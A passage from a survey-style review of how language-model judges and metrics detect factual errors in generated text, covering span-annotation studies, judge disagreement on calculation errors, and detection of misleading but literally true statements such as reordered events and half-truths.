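A language model prompted as a judge can read the whole source and text together. It doesn't need a database query for "led" or a fixed threshold for "strong", and it can consider which players the text has already mentioned. It is also far cheaper than a human annotator.

Leading language models now solve research problems in mathematics, so they can add 25 and 21 to check a half-time score. A model used as a judge may still accept a wrong score for at least four reasons. It may not identify the claim as one that needs a calculation. It may identify such claims but not do the calculation for every one in a long text. It may lack the data. Or it may apply a different threshold from the annotators and accept a number that they marked as wrong.

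### What goes in and what comes out

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, define the task formally. (Two of them had also built the Charles-UPF basketball entry.) The judge receives a text $Y$, its source $X$, a set of error types $C$ and written guidelines $G$. It returns a list of marks, each with a start, an end, a type and a reason. With the invented quarter scores as the source, a good mark on the wrong half-time sentence might look like this:

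```json
{"reason": "The quarters add up to 52-46 for the Suns",
 "text": "outscored the Suns 59 to 42",
 "annotation_type": 0}
```

Type 0 means the passage contradicts the data. The model has to explain the error before it quotes the words. A program then searches the text for the quote to find its position.

The search for a judge's quoted words can fail even when the judge has found a real error. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) compare three ways for a model to point at words: quoting them, copying out the whole text with tags around them, or giving their position as numbers. Models count characters badly, so the position numbers are often wrong. Quoted words may occur twice in the text. Models also tend to correct what they copy, including false statements. A judge that has worked out the right score could therefore quote the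 claim with the corrected score, "52 to 46", instead of the false one, and the program would not find those words in the text. Semin and colleagues solve the copying problem by restricting the model, while it quotes, to words that continue a passage of the text.

### Six judges and 45 crowdworkers

Kasner and colleagues downloaded new data on weather forecasts, phones and football matches, so that the judges could not have seen the annotated texts in training. Four language models wrote 1,296 summaries of about five sentences each. Crowdworkers annotated 1,200 of them, and the researchers annotated the other 96 to choose a prompt and to test the crowdworkers. Of the 230 people who took the qualification test, 50 passed and 45 went on to annotate. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about \$500 with crowdworkers and \$3.60 with the cheapest commercial judge, OpenAI's o3-mini.

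The six error types were contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. A miscopied number and a miscalculated one both count as contradictory, so the results don't show whether judges handle one better than the other. However, the texts do contain derived facts. In the prompt's example of a contradiction, the text mentions 2°C although the temperature never drops below 4°C. To detect that error, a judge has to find the lowest of all the readings.

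The researchers measured agreement by the characters that two sets of marks share. If $A$ is the judge's set of marks and $|a|$ is the length of a mark in characters, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{|a \cap \hat{a}|}{|a|}$$

where $a \cap \hat{a}$ is the part of the mark that a human mark also covers. Recall is the same calculation from the human side, and $F_1$ combines the two into one score.

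This measure is strict. If a person marks "59 to 42" and the judge marks "outscored the Suns 59 to 42", they have found the same error, but only 8 of the judge's 27 characters overlap with the human mark. Precision is then 0.30, recall is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.46. The low scores below partly reflect such differences in length. A match also requires the same error type, except in the last column.

| Judge | Marks per text | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | $F_1$, any type |
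|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| o3-mini | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The crowdworkers made 2.5 marks per text. A second crowdworker annotated 475 of the texts, which gives a human standard for comparison. Claude, o3-mini and Gemini mostly agreed with a crowdworker at least as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

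That standard is low, because when the researchers checked 108 of the crowdworkers' marks, they judged only 49 to be fully correct. A judge can therefore match a crowdworker and still be wrong about half the time. The researchers agreed better among themselves, with an average $F_1$ of 0.44, but on only 12 texts.

### What reasoning changed

DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 is the fairest test of the effect of reasoning, because the study's version of DeepSeek-R1 was built on Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-R1 had much higher precision (0.32 against 0.18) and the same recall, with fewer than half as many marks. When matches didn't require the same error type, its recall was lower than Llama's (0.31 against 0.39). Reasoning seems to have reduced false alarms without finding more of the errors that people had marked. If judges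 missed errors mainly because they didn't work through the numbers, recall should have risen too. This is only a hint, because the human marks are unreliable.

Asking Llama 3.3 to think step by step made it worse. On the 84 texts used to choose the prompt, its $F_1$ fell from 0.20 to 0.09 and its marks fell from 2.4 to 0.8 per text. Kasner and colleagues explain that the model noticed errors but left them unmarked whenever it could find some argument against marking them.

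The researchers also checked 108 of the judges' marks on these texts by hand, without knowing which judge had made them. Of the 54 marks by the three reasoning models, 33 were correct and 2 were plainly wrong. Of the 54 by the other three judges, 19 were correct and 24 were plainly wrong. The rest were partly right, had the wrong error type or were impossible to decide. The difference between the two groups is large, but these shares don't estimate a judge's overall precision because the sample had equal numbers of each error type.

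The judge models wrongly marked some small numerical differences, such as rounded values, as misleading, although the guidelines accept 11°C for 10.71°C in a weather forecast. Clearer instructions might prevent this. Other mistakes came from misreading the data. For example, one judge wrote that the source had no wind speeds when it did. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error but gave an explanation that the passage agreed with the data.

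Detailed guidelines mattered more than asking Llama to give reasons. Removing the guidelines lowered its $F_1$ on the 84 texts from 0.20 to 0.11, while removing the request for reasons raised it slightly, to 0.22.

### Experts check the marks on basketball summaries

*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) uses five openly available language models to mark errors independently and a sixth to merge the marks that refer to the same problem. The metric discards the marks of any model whose overall score for the text is far from the average. Five experts checked the metric's marks on 40 basketball summaries.

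The combined judge made 366 marks. The experts accepted 303 of them (83%) as real errors, but only 63% of the explanations as correct. A small Llama model trained on the combined judge's output did worse, with 72% of its marks and 39% of its explanations correct. An older metric, TIGERScore, made only 65 marks, and 32% of them were real errors.

Even on the 303 real errors, the combined judge gave a fully correct explanation for only 218. Its explanation was wrong for 20, and the rest were incomplete, vague or partly right. The judge may therefore mark a wrong half-time score as an error without having calculated the correct one.

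The experts checked only what the judge had marked, so their work doesn't directly measure how many errors it missed. The judge found about 7.6 real errors per summary, and the summaries in the shared task had about 20 each. If these 40 summaries had a similar number, a rough estimate is that the judge missed more than half of the errors, although a single mark can cover several errors on a gold mistake list. For comparison, Charles-UPF's specialised entry found 69% of the errors in the shared task. Kartáč and colleagues don't divide the errors by type, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors needed a calculation.

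### Hotels and conversations

Language-model judges and people both become less consistent when the error is a matter of interpretation. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied hotel highlights, short selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Two groups of crowdworkers and several models marked errors in 496 highlights. The table gives the $F_1$ for overlapping marks of any type, with a range where a model's score depended on which human group it was compared with.

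| Comparison | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| People with people | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with people | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 with people | 0.16 | 0.20 to 0.23 |

The language models and the human annotators marked largely different words, but so did the two groups of human annotators. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reached the human level. Their figures support this for the longer descriptions, but on the shorter ones GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The human marks were poor here too. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in 32 of 60 sampled marks.

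The models also differed greatly in how much they marked. GPT-4o made 556 marks, the two human groups made 320 and 315, and Gemma 3 made 178. OpenAI's o3-mini made very few, but they were accurate. When the researchers told the models to be more lenient and showed them a correct highlight, the models marked more errors, so a developer can't assume that an instruction will move a judge's threshold in the intended direction. Hotel highlights rarely need arithmetic, so the disagreement can't come mainly from calculation.

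In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges on 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. In-house annotators had recorded which types of error each summary contained. The models received a definition and examples of one error type at a time. The table gives their balanced accuracy, in per cent, on whole summaries for five of the types.

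| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of the conversation in the wrong order | 78 | 73 |
| Something a speaker said presented as fact | 78 | 57 |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 71 | 73 |
| Details from the conversation linked wrongly | 69 | 54 |
| Changed meaning | 55 | 52 |

Unlike several older metrics, both judges did fairly well on errors in the order of turns, which involve a relation between statements. But they did little better than chance on changes in meaning, including exaggeration, misread idioms and questions reported as statements.

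Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models accept changes in meaning more readily than the annotators did, and they describe their own annotation as moderately harsh. The models would then have a higher threshold for calling a change an error, but balanced accuracy can't confirm this. A lenient judge might catch 15% of the faulty summaries and accept 95% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. A judge that could barely tell faulty summaries from sound ones might catch 55% and accept 55%, with the same result. Separate figures for misses and false alarms would distinguish the two cases.

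### Texts that condense a series of numbers

Weather forecasts and chart captions depend heavily on derived facts, since a few sentences have to condense many readings into highs, lows and trends. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark errors in texts on five subjects. Three researchers marked 240 of the same texts, 48 on each subject. The following averages are worked out from their counts:

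| Errors marked per text | Researchers | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Chart captions | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Descriptions of people, places and things | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Ice hockey reports | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The gap is widest for weather, where the judges marked about twice as many errors as the researchers. People may overlook errors when they have to compare a text with pages of readings. The judges may also flag acceptable simplifications, or split one mistake into several. In one of the paper's examples, the source gives 7.46°C and overcast clouds for 6 p.m. on 3 January, but the forecast gives them for 4 January. An annotator could mark this as one error, in the date, or as two, in the temperature and the clouds. The judges are not simply stricter than people, since they marked fewer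 errors than the researchers in the ice hockey reports.

The two judges also disagreed. In the 48 forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 167 passages as incorrect and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 218 as incorrect and 57 as misleading. Across all five subjects, their correlation for incorrect facts was 0.62 word by word, 0.68 for the number of errors in each text and 0.94 for each system's average.

The researchers showed the same pattern, with agreement of 0.37 word by word and 0.90 for system averages, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.1's averages also correlated with theirs, at 0.73 to 0.94 depending on the subject, but each figure is based on only four systems. Song and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge is good enough for ranking systems. However, a judge can rank systems correctly and still miss a whole kind of error, as long as the better systems also make fewer of the errors it does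 catch.

### One set of answers, two counts of calculation errors

The choice of judge can change what counts as a calculation error. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* examines a financial competition in which each case requires two numbers, the value a company reported and the value that other figures in its filing imply. The first check that fails determines the label. An answer in the wrong format is a structural error, a wrong reported value is an extraction error, and a wrong calculated value after a correct reported one is a calculation error.

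The organisers' official judge was a language model, GPT-5 mini. They also gave entrants a simple program that compares the numbers. For one rule-based system they published the results of both judges on the same 680 cases:

| Label | Program | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 216 | 225 | +9 |
| Structural error | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Extraction error | 74 | 27 | −47 |
| Calculation error | 390 | 427 | +37 |

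Calculation errors make up 84% of the system's errors according to the program and 94% according to the language model. The system's arithmetic is the same in both columns, but the judges differed in how often they accepted the reported value. A judge checks the calculated value only after accepting the reported one, so a wrong calculation counts as a calculation error only in those cases. The language model must have accepted at least 46 reported values that the program had rejected.

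The organisers attribute this to the language model recognising the same number written in a different way, which would mean the program's labels were wrong. The audit raises the possibility that the language model instead accepted some reported values that were wrong. The published totals fit both explanations, and only the labels for individual cases could show which is right. The language model did not always give higher scores than the program. It gave the audit's own entry 96.32%, slightly below the program's 96.62%.

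The audit proposes reporting accuracy on the calculated value separately for cases where the reported value matches the reference. That way, a judge's leniency about one number would not change the error count for the other.

### Why would a judge that can add miss a wrong sum?

The clearest evidence concerns missing data, because an experimenter can remove a fact and leave everything else unchanged. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a newer document has replaced an internet standard. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught all 24 faults and Gemini caught 22. When the judges also received a record that was presented as authoritative but left out those replacements, GPT-5.5 caught only 10 and Gemini only 4.

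When a heading called the same record an unverified note, GPT-5.5 again caught all 24 and Gemini caught 18. False alarms also returned, with GPT-5.5 wrongly flagging 10 of 48 sound cases, compared with none when it had the authoritative record. The judges seem to have assumed that the authoritative record was complete and taken a missing entry as evidence that nothing was wrong. A judge given a box score without the quarter scores might similarly accept a half-time score that it would otherwise have questioned.

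The judges of the weather, phone and football texts had the same data as the models that wrote the texts, so missing data can't explain most of the contradictions they overlooked. They may have misread the data.

A difference in how much error each judge tolerates is harder to isolate. One of *FinDVer*'s claims about company reports is that a deficit rose by "approximately 38.33%", from \$84,255 to \$116,603. The actual rise is 38.39%, and the official label is "refuted". *MFMDQwen* (2026) reports that a model accepted the claim, and treats this as a failure to calculate. But the model would have given the same verdict if it had calculated 38.39% and considered the claim close enough.

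Varying the size of the error would help separate these two explanations. A judge that calculates and then allows a margin should accept 38.33% and reject 48%, whereas one that never calculates should treat them alike unless one looks implausible. In Aarnes and Setty's tests, models missed small changes to claims more often than large ones, which suggests that tolerance plays some part, but most of those claims required only a comparison of values.

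The annotation studies don't show whether a judge missed an error because it didn't detect the need for a calculation or because it detected the need but skipped the calculation, since the error goes unmarked either way. A follow-up test could first give the same judge each missed claim on its own. A correct answer would show that the judge has the data and can do the calculation. The next step would be to vary the text around the claim. If judges skip checks, they should miss more errors as the number of claims grows. If they don't detect the need for a calculation, wording should matter more than length, and they should miss an error in "the Grizzlies were ahead at the break" more often than one in "the Grizzlies' first-half total was higher than the Suns'".

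Some newer systems try to prevent both failures by making the checks explicit. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two language models list the numerical statements in a scientific paper and assign each to one of eleven kinds of check, such as a ratio or a column total. Code then does the arithmetic. The judge in *LOOMSUM* (2026) separately rates a claim's numbers, its trend or comparison, and the connection between them. For "the Suns led 46-52 at half-time", such a judge would have to rate the word "led" separately from the two totals, which are correct.

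## Collected and constructed texts: true sentences that mislead

A checker can confirm every name and number in a passage and still miss that it leads readers to believe something false, such as that Isaiah Thomas played for the Grizzlies. No automatic entry in the 2021 basketball task correctly labelled an error of this kind, but the test set had only eight such errors. Researchers have since studied larger collections, some taken from real system output and some built for the purpose.

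### Why readers infer more than the words state

Linguists separate semantics, the information a text states, from pragmatics, the information readers infer from the text and its context. Reiter, in *Pragmatic correctness is a challenge for NLG*, applies this distinction to natural language generation (NLG), the automatic writing of text. Readers assume that each sentence fits the document's overall story and probably relates to the sentence before it, so they infer the connection themselves.

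Reiter saw this happen in Babytalk, a project that generated clinical summaries for doctors. One example reads "The nurse gave the baby morphine. The baby's core temperature increased." Doctors often took this to mean that the morphine had caused the rise. If it hadn't, they were left with a false belief even though both sentences were true. The doctors worried about such inferences.

A checker with the baby's records would find the dose and the temperature and accept both sentences. To detect the problem, it would have to predict that a reader will infer "the morphine raised the temperature" and then test that claim. The claim is hard to test because a list of doses and readings doesn't show causes. The inference about Thomas is easy to test, because the box score shows his team, but hard to predict.

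A true sentence can mislead because of what is left out, as well as because of the sentences around it. Reiter (2023), in *texts accurate but not appropriate*, gives two accurate statements about Tesla's shares, that they had quadrupled in three years and that they had lost two-thirds of their value in one year. Together, these mean that the price rose twelvefold in two years and then fell by two-thirds. A reader who sees only the first statement will get a very different impression.

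### Summaries made only of copied sentences

Extractive summarisers copy passages from a document, so no name or number in their output can differ from the source, which makes that output a useful test. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 such summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles, and had two annotators check each one for five problems. Most of the examples below come from an article about an Indian army team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest.

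| Problem | Example | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | "That's why" the team is going now follows a sentence about climbers failing to reach the top, not the one about rubbish | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete reference | The summary opens with "That's why" and never gives the reason | 247 (15.4%) |
| Wrong link | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash" | 18 (1.1%) |
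| Incomplete link | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | Readers of a different summary would think that footballers and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest | 79 (4.9%) |

In all, 484 summaries (30%) had at least one problem. Many of these would confuse readers more than mislead them. For example, readers can see that something is missing when a summary opens with "That's why". Excluding the two incomplete types leaves 79 to 160 summaries (5% to 10%), depending on how much the other three types overlap. This is still a considerable share for texts in which every word comes from the source.

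Two of the systems chose the passages that best matched a human-written summary by ROUGE score, and they had the most problems. Copying the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest, since the opening of a news story usually makes sense by itself.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the annotations with the scores of five existing metrics and of their own, ExtEval. The table gives the correlations.

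| Metric | All five problems | Other misleading information only |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| FactCC | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DAE | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| QuestEval | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| ExtEval | 0.54 | 0.04 |

DAE does poorly here, although it was the best metric for errors between statements in the FRANK collection. BERTScore's lead may come from its word vectors, which change slightly when the surrounding sentences change.

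Zhang and colleagues built ExtEval from four checks, and a summary's score is their sum:

1. A trained model groups the words that refer to the same thing, once in the article and once in the summary. If "that" belongs to different groups in the two, the reference is wrong.
2. If a pronoun or a phrase like "the team" comes first in its group in the summary but not in the article, the reference is incomplete.
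3. If a sentence contains a linking word such as "but" and the summary lacks the sentence it links to, the link is broken.
4. If the average sentiment of the summary differs from that of the article, the summary may be biased.

The metric flagged 32 references as wrong, 28 of them correctly, and missed about half of the wrong references the annotators had marked. A simple program repaired 16 of the 28 by replacing the faulty reference with the full name or phrase from the article.

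The first three checks need a source that contains the same sentences, so they don't transfer to rewritten text. They also depend on a visible signal, such as a pronoun or a linking word, but the two sentences about morphine have no linking word, and Thomas appears under his full name. Zhang and colleagues left unmarked links out of their definitions of wrong and incomplete links because such cases were rare in their data and annotators would have disagreed about them. As a result, ExtEval is good at finding broken connections, but its 0.04 on other misleading information is no better than the older metrics' results.

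### True events in a false order

Collected texts rarely come with a matching version that doesn't mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) therefore constructed such pairs for MontageLie, a benchmark introduced in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* and named after the film technique of rearranging scenes to create new meaning. In their illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the text puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts to Amy.

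They started with 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happens after the ones before. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

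where $n$ is the number of events. Five events form ten pairs. Swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and gives 0.1, and moving the last event to the front reverses four and gives 0.4. The easiest level of the benchmark has values from 0.80 to 0.90, and the hardest from 0.05 to 0.15.

The scores below are the chance, in per cent, that a metric rates the correct summary above the false story. Guessing gives 50.

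| Metric | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| SummaC, simple version | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

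The most informative comparison is between FActScore and the GPT-4o-mini judge, because both use the same model. The model does clearly better than chance when it reads the whole text, but no better than chance when it first splits the text into atomic facts and checks them one at a time. The splitting must therefore discard the information about order. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and today's much stronger models would probably score higher, but a stronger model inside FActScore would only confirm more reliably that each event took place.

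Zheng and colleagues also rewrote the texts with devices such as flashbacks, which change the order in which events are told but not the order in which they happened. The metrics' scores hardly changed, which the researchers count as a strength. But it is a strength only if a metric can also detect a false order of events, since a metric that ignores order would pass the same test.

Their remedy, DoveScore, adds a check on order. A language model separates events from lasting descriptions and checks each against the source. It then sorts the confirmed events twice, by their order in the source and by their order in the text. If $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, $\alpha$ is the share of all the facts that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus ShuffleD for the two orders, then

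$$\text{score} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

This raises FActScore's 50.5 to 65.3, but the result is only about one point above the same model used as a judge, and slightly below it at the hardest level. One possible reason is the formula. In a text with eight events and two descriptions, all true, the events form 28 pairs, so reversing one pair lowers the score only to 0.97, even if the order of those two events determines who was to blame. One false event would lower it to 0.90. A few mistakes by the sorting model could easily hide a penalty as small as the one for a reversed pair.

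Zheng and colleagues check the order of events but no other relation between them. The morphine summary would pass, because the dose did come before the rise in temperature. Their false stories may also be a little easier to detect than real misleading texts. The model that wrote them was told that each event follows the last, so some may state the false order with a word like "then". Annotators who checked 200 stories found that nearly all kept the original events and nearly all changed the meaning, but they did not record whether the change was stated or implied.

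### Half-truths and missing context

Political claims often mislead by omission. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as a claim that is factually accurate but omits evidence that would significantly change how plausible its implied message is. One example is "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had risen, but electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president, which undermines the suggestion that Obama's policies were responsible.

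They tested checkers on 2,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, 406 of which they class as half-true. The checkers received evidence from PolitiFact's articles without the verdicts. ProgramFC, which breaks a claim into steps and combines the answers, found 6.9% of the half-truths. HiSS, which splits a claim into smaller claims for a language model to check, found 37.9%.

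Tang and colleagues then added a second stage, TRACER, which works on the verdicts of an existing checker:

1. Separate the evidence that the claim already presents from the evidence it leaves out.
2. Write down the conclusion that the claim invites.
3. List the assumptions behind that conclusion, and ask of each whether the conclusion would become less likely if it were false.
4. Look for omitted evidence that bears on the assumptions that matter, and reconsider the verdict.

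TRACER raised HiSS's recall on half-truths from 37.9% to 66.8% and its precision from 53.7% to 55.3%. HiSS found about 117 more half-truths, but it also wrongly labelled about 86 more claims as half-truths. Writing down the invited conclusion, without the third step, raised the combined score for precision and recall from 44.4 to 50.9, so a checker benefits from stating what a reader will infer before it judges the claim.

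The labels are a weak point. Tang and colleagues merged PolitiFact's "Mostly True" and "Half True" ratings into one class. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) defines a "Half True" statement as only partially accurate, so some of these claims contain a plain error. "Mostly False" covers statements that have an element of truth but ignore facts "that would give a different impression". Many of those could be half-truths in the ordinary sense, but the benchmark counts them as false. An example from *Beware of deception* (2023), which used similar labels earlier, shows how mixed the merged class is. An advertisement claimed that Florida's governor had cut education "to pay for" tax breaks, and fact-checkers found the causal link murky. The advertisement states that link outright, so a reader doesn't have to infer it.

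The checkers also get a great deal of help in this test, because a journalist had already found the missing context and put it in the article. A checker that starts from the claim alone would first have to work out what might be missing. Two newer systems concentrate on this step. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes one that writes out the missing fact as a sentence and reasons with it. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which language models debate a claim in assigned roles.

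News previews allow a more direct test, because the full article is available for comparison. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied previews that consist of a headline and a picture. A language model described what a reader would understand from the preview alone, and then from the whole article. If the two descriptions differed substantially, the preview counted as misleading. The table shows how several models did on 1,000 previews, half of them misleading.

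| Model | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the labels | 75% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to contrast the two readings | 88% | 84% |

Reasoning raised both recall and false alarms in the small model, but in the large model it raised only false alarms. Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning raises both therefore holds only for the small model. Training the small model to contrast the two readings made it much more sensitive than training it on the labels alone, but its overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 86%, so much of the change was that it flagged more readily.

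Li and colleagues limited their dataset to clear cases by keeping a preview only if Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 independently gave it the same label. Human annotators then agreed with more than 94% of the labels, but the filter had already removed the previews on which readers were most likely to disagree.

TRACER and the preview test both rely on a language model to predict what people will conclude. A model's fluent writing is poor evidence that it can do this. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) found in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* that how well models judge whether language suits its context was only weakly related to how well they produce suitable language.

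### Annotators use the same label for different errors

Studies of computer-written text that mark errors by type usually have a label for misleading statements, but they define it differently.

| Study | What the label covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter, basketball | A true statement that misleads where it stands | Thomas's 15 points in a passage about the Grizzlies |
| Sundararajan and colleagues, basketball (2025) | Anything that leads readers to misinterpret the game, such as actions by players who took no part | Christian Wood, who was on neither team |
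| Sundararajan and colleagues, ToTTo (2024) | Includes unsupported assumptions | A senator "lost renomination" to a candidate of the other party |
| *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024) | A fact that misleads in its context | A phone "available in black color" that also comes in blue and grey |

Only the first and last examples are true sentences. The sentence crediting a play to someone who wasn't in the game is false, and under the 2021 rules it would probably count as a wrong name. The senator example comes from *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024), which examines descriptions of Wikipedia tables from a collection called ToTTo. That sentence is also false, because a politician loses renomination to a rival within the party.

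Because of these differences, a metric can score above zero on context errors, as Sundararajan and colleagues defined them in 2025, without taking any account of what a reader infers. For example, a program that looks up every name in the box score would catch the sentence about Christian Wood but find nothing wrong with the one about Isaiah Thomas.

*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024) marks the sentence about the phone as misleading because it suggests that black is the only colour. The ToTTo study classifies a text that leaves out information but contains no false statement as an omission, not an error. For the smaller of two models, 36% of the texts had omissions and 17% had errors, so treating some omissions as misleading could change the error rate considerably.

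Even with a shared definition, annotators often mark different passages. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, crowdworkers marked 2.2% of all words as misleading and GPT-4 marked 1.5%, but both marked only 0.1%, or about 3% of the words that either marked. For words marked as contradicting the data, that share was about 20%. In the 2025 basketball study, two annotators both found 108 of 112 number errors, but only 6 of 9 context errors and 4 of 13 errors in subjective wording. Nine context errors are too few for a firm comparison.

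The extractive summaries give a better estimate because the annotators could correct oversights. When only one of the two had marked a summary as misleading, the other looked at it again, knowing the partner's answer. Even so, they agreed on only 79 of the 149 summaries that at least one had marked. They resolved every disagreement about references and links by discussion.

Some of this disagreement reflects differences between readers. A fan who knows the Suns' players won't think Thomas played for the Grizzlies, but a newcomer probably will. A gold mistake list has to record one answer for both. Evaluators could instead ask a group of readers which team Thomas played for and report the share who answer wrongly. This would fit the definition of a context error better than an expert's guess about readers, but it would cost far more per text.

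### Is this a question of fact or of style?

One could argue that these cases don't belong in a factual-error metric, because every sentence is true and the fault is in the arrangement, which is an editor's responsibility. Valjakka and colleagues' two formal standards support this view, since a text fails either one only because of a claim it makes, and a reader's inference isn't a claim in the text. To penalise inferences, a developer would also have to decide which reader's inferences count, and could no longer settle a dispute by pointing to the data.

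Reiter replies that accuracy includes pragmatic correctness, and that a text which is literally true but misleads its reader "is not acceptable". In 2020 he made nearly the same point, calling such errors unacceptable in most uses of texts written from data. He argues from the text's purpose. A doctor reads a summary to decide on treatment, and a false belief about morphine can affect that decision whether it came from a false sentence or from two true ones.

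The objection is convincing for some of the evidence. Readers can tell that a summary that opens with "But" is badly edited, so counting it as a factual error inflates the 30% figure for extractive summaries. The objection also gives a good reason to report context errors separately, because annotators agree on them less often than on wrong numbers. Reiter himself writes in the *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026) that language-model judges seem to work well in some cases and not in others, and that many researchers use them without checking whether they work in their own case.

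It is much weaker for Thomas and for the reordered stories, where nothing warns the reader. Those texts lack information, so better phrasing alone would not repair them. When Li and colleagues corrected misleading headlines, they allowed at most three extra words. Three words, "for the Suns", are enough for Thomas. They add a fact from the box score, which any metric could check once the text stated it.
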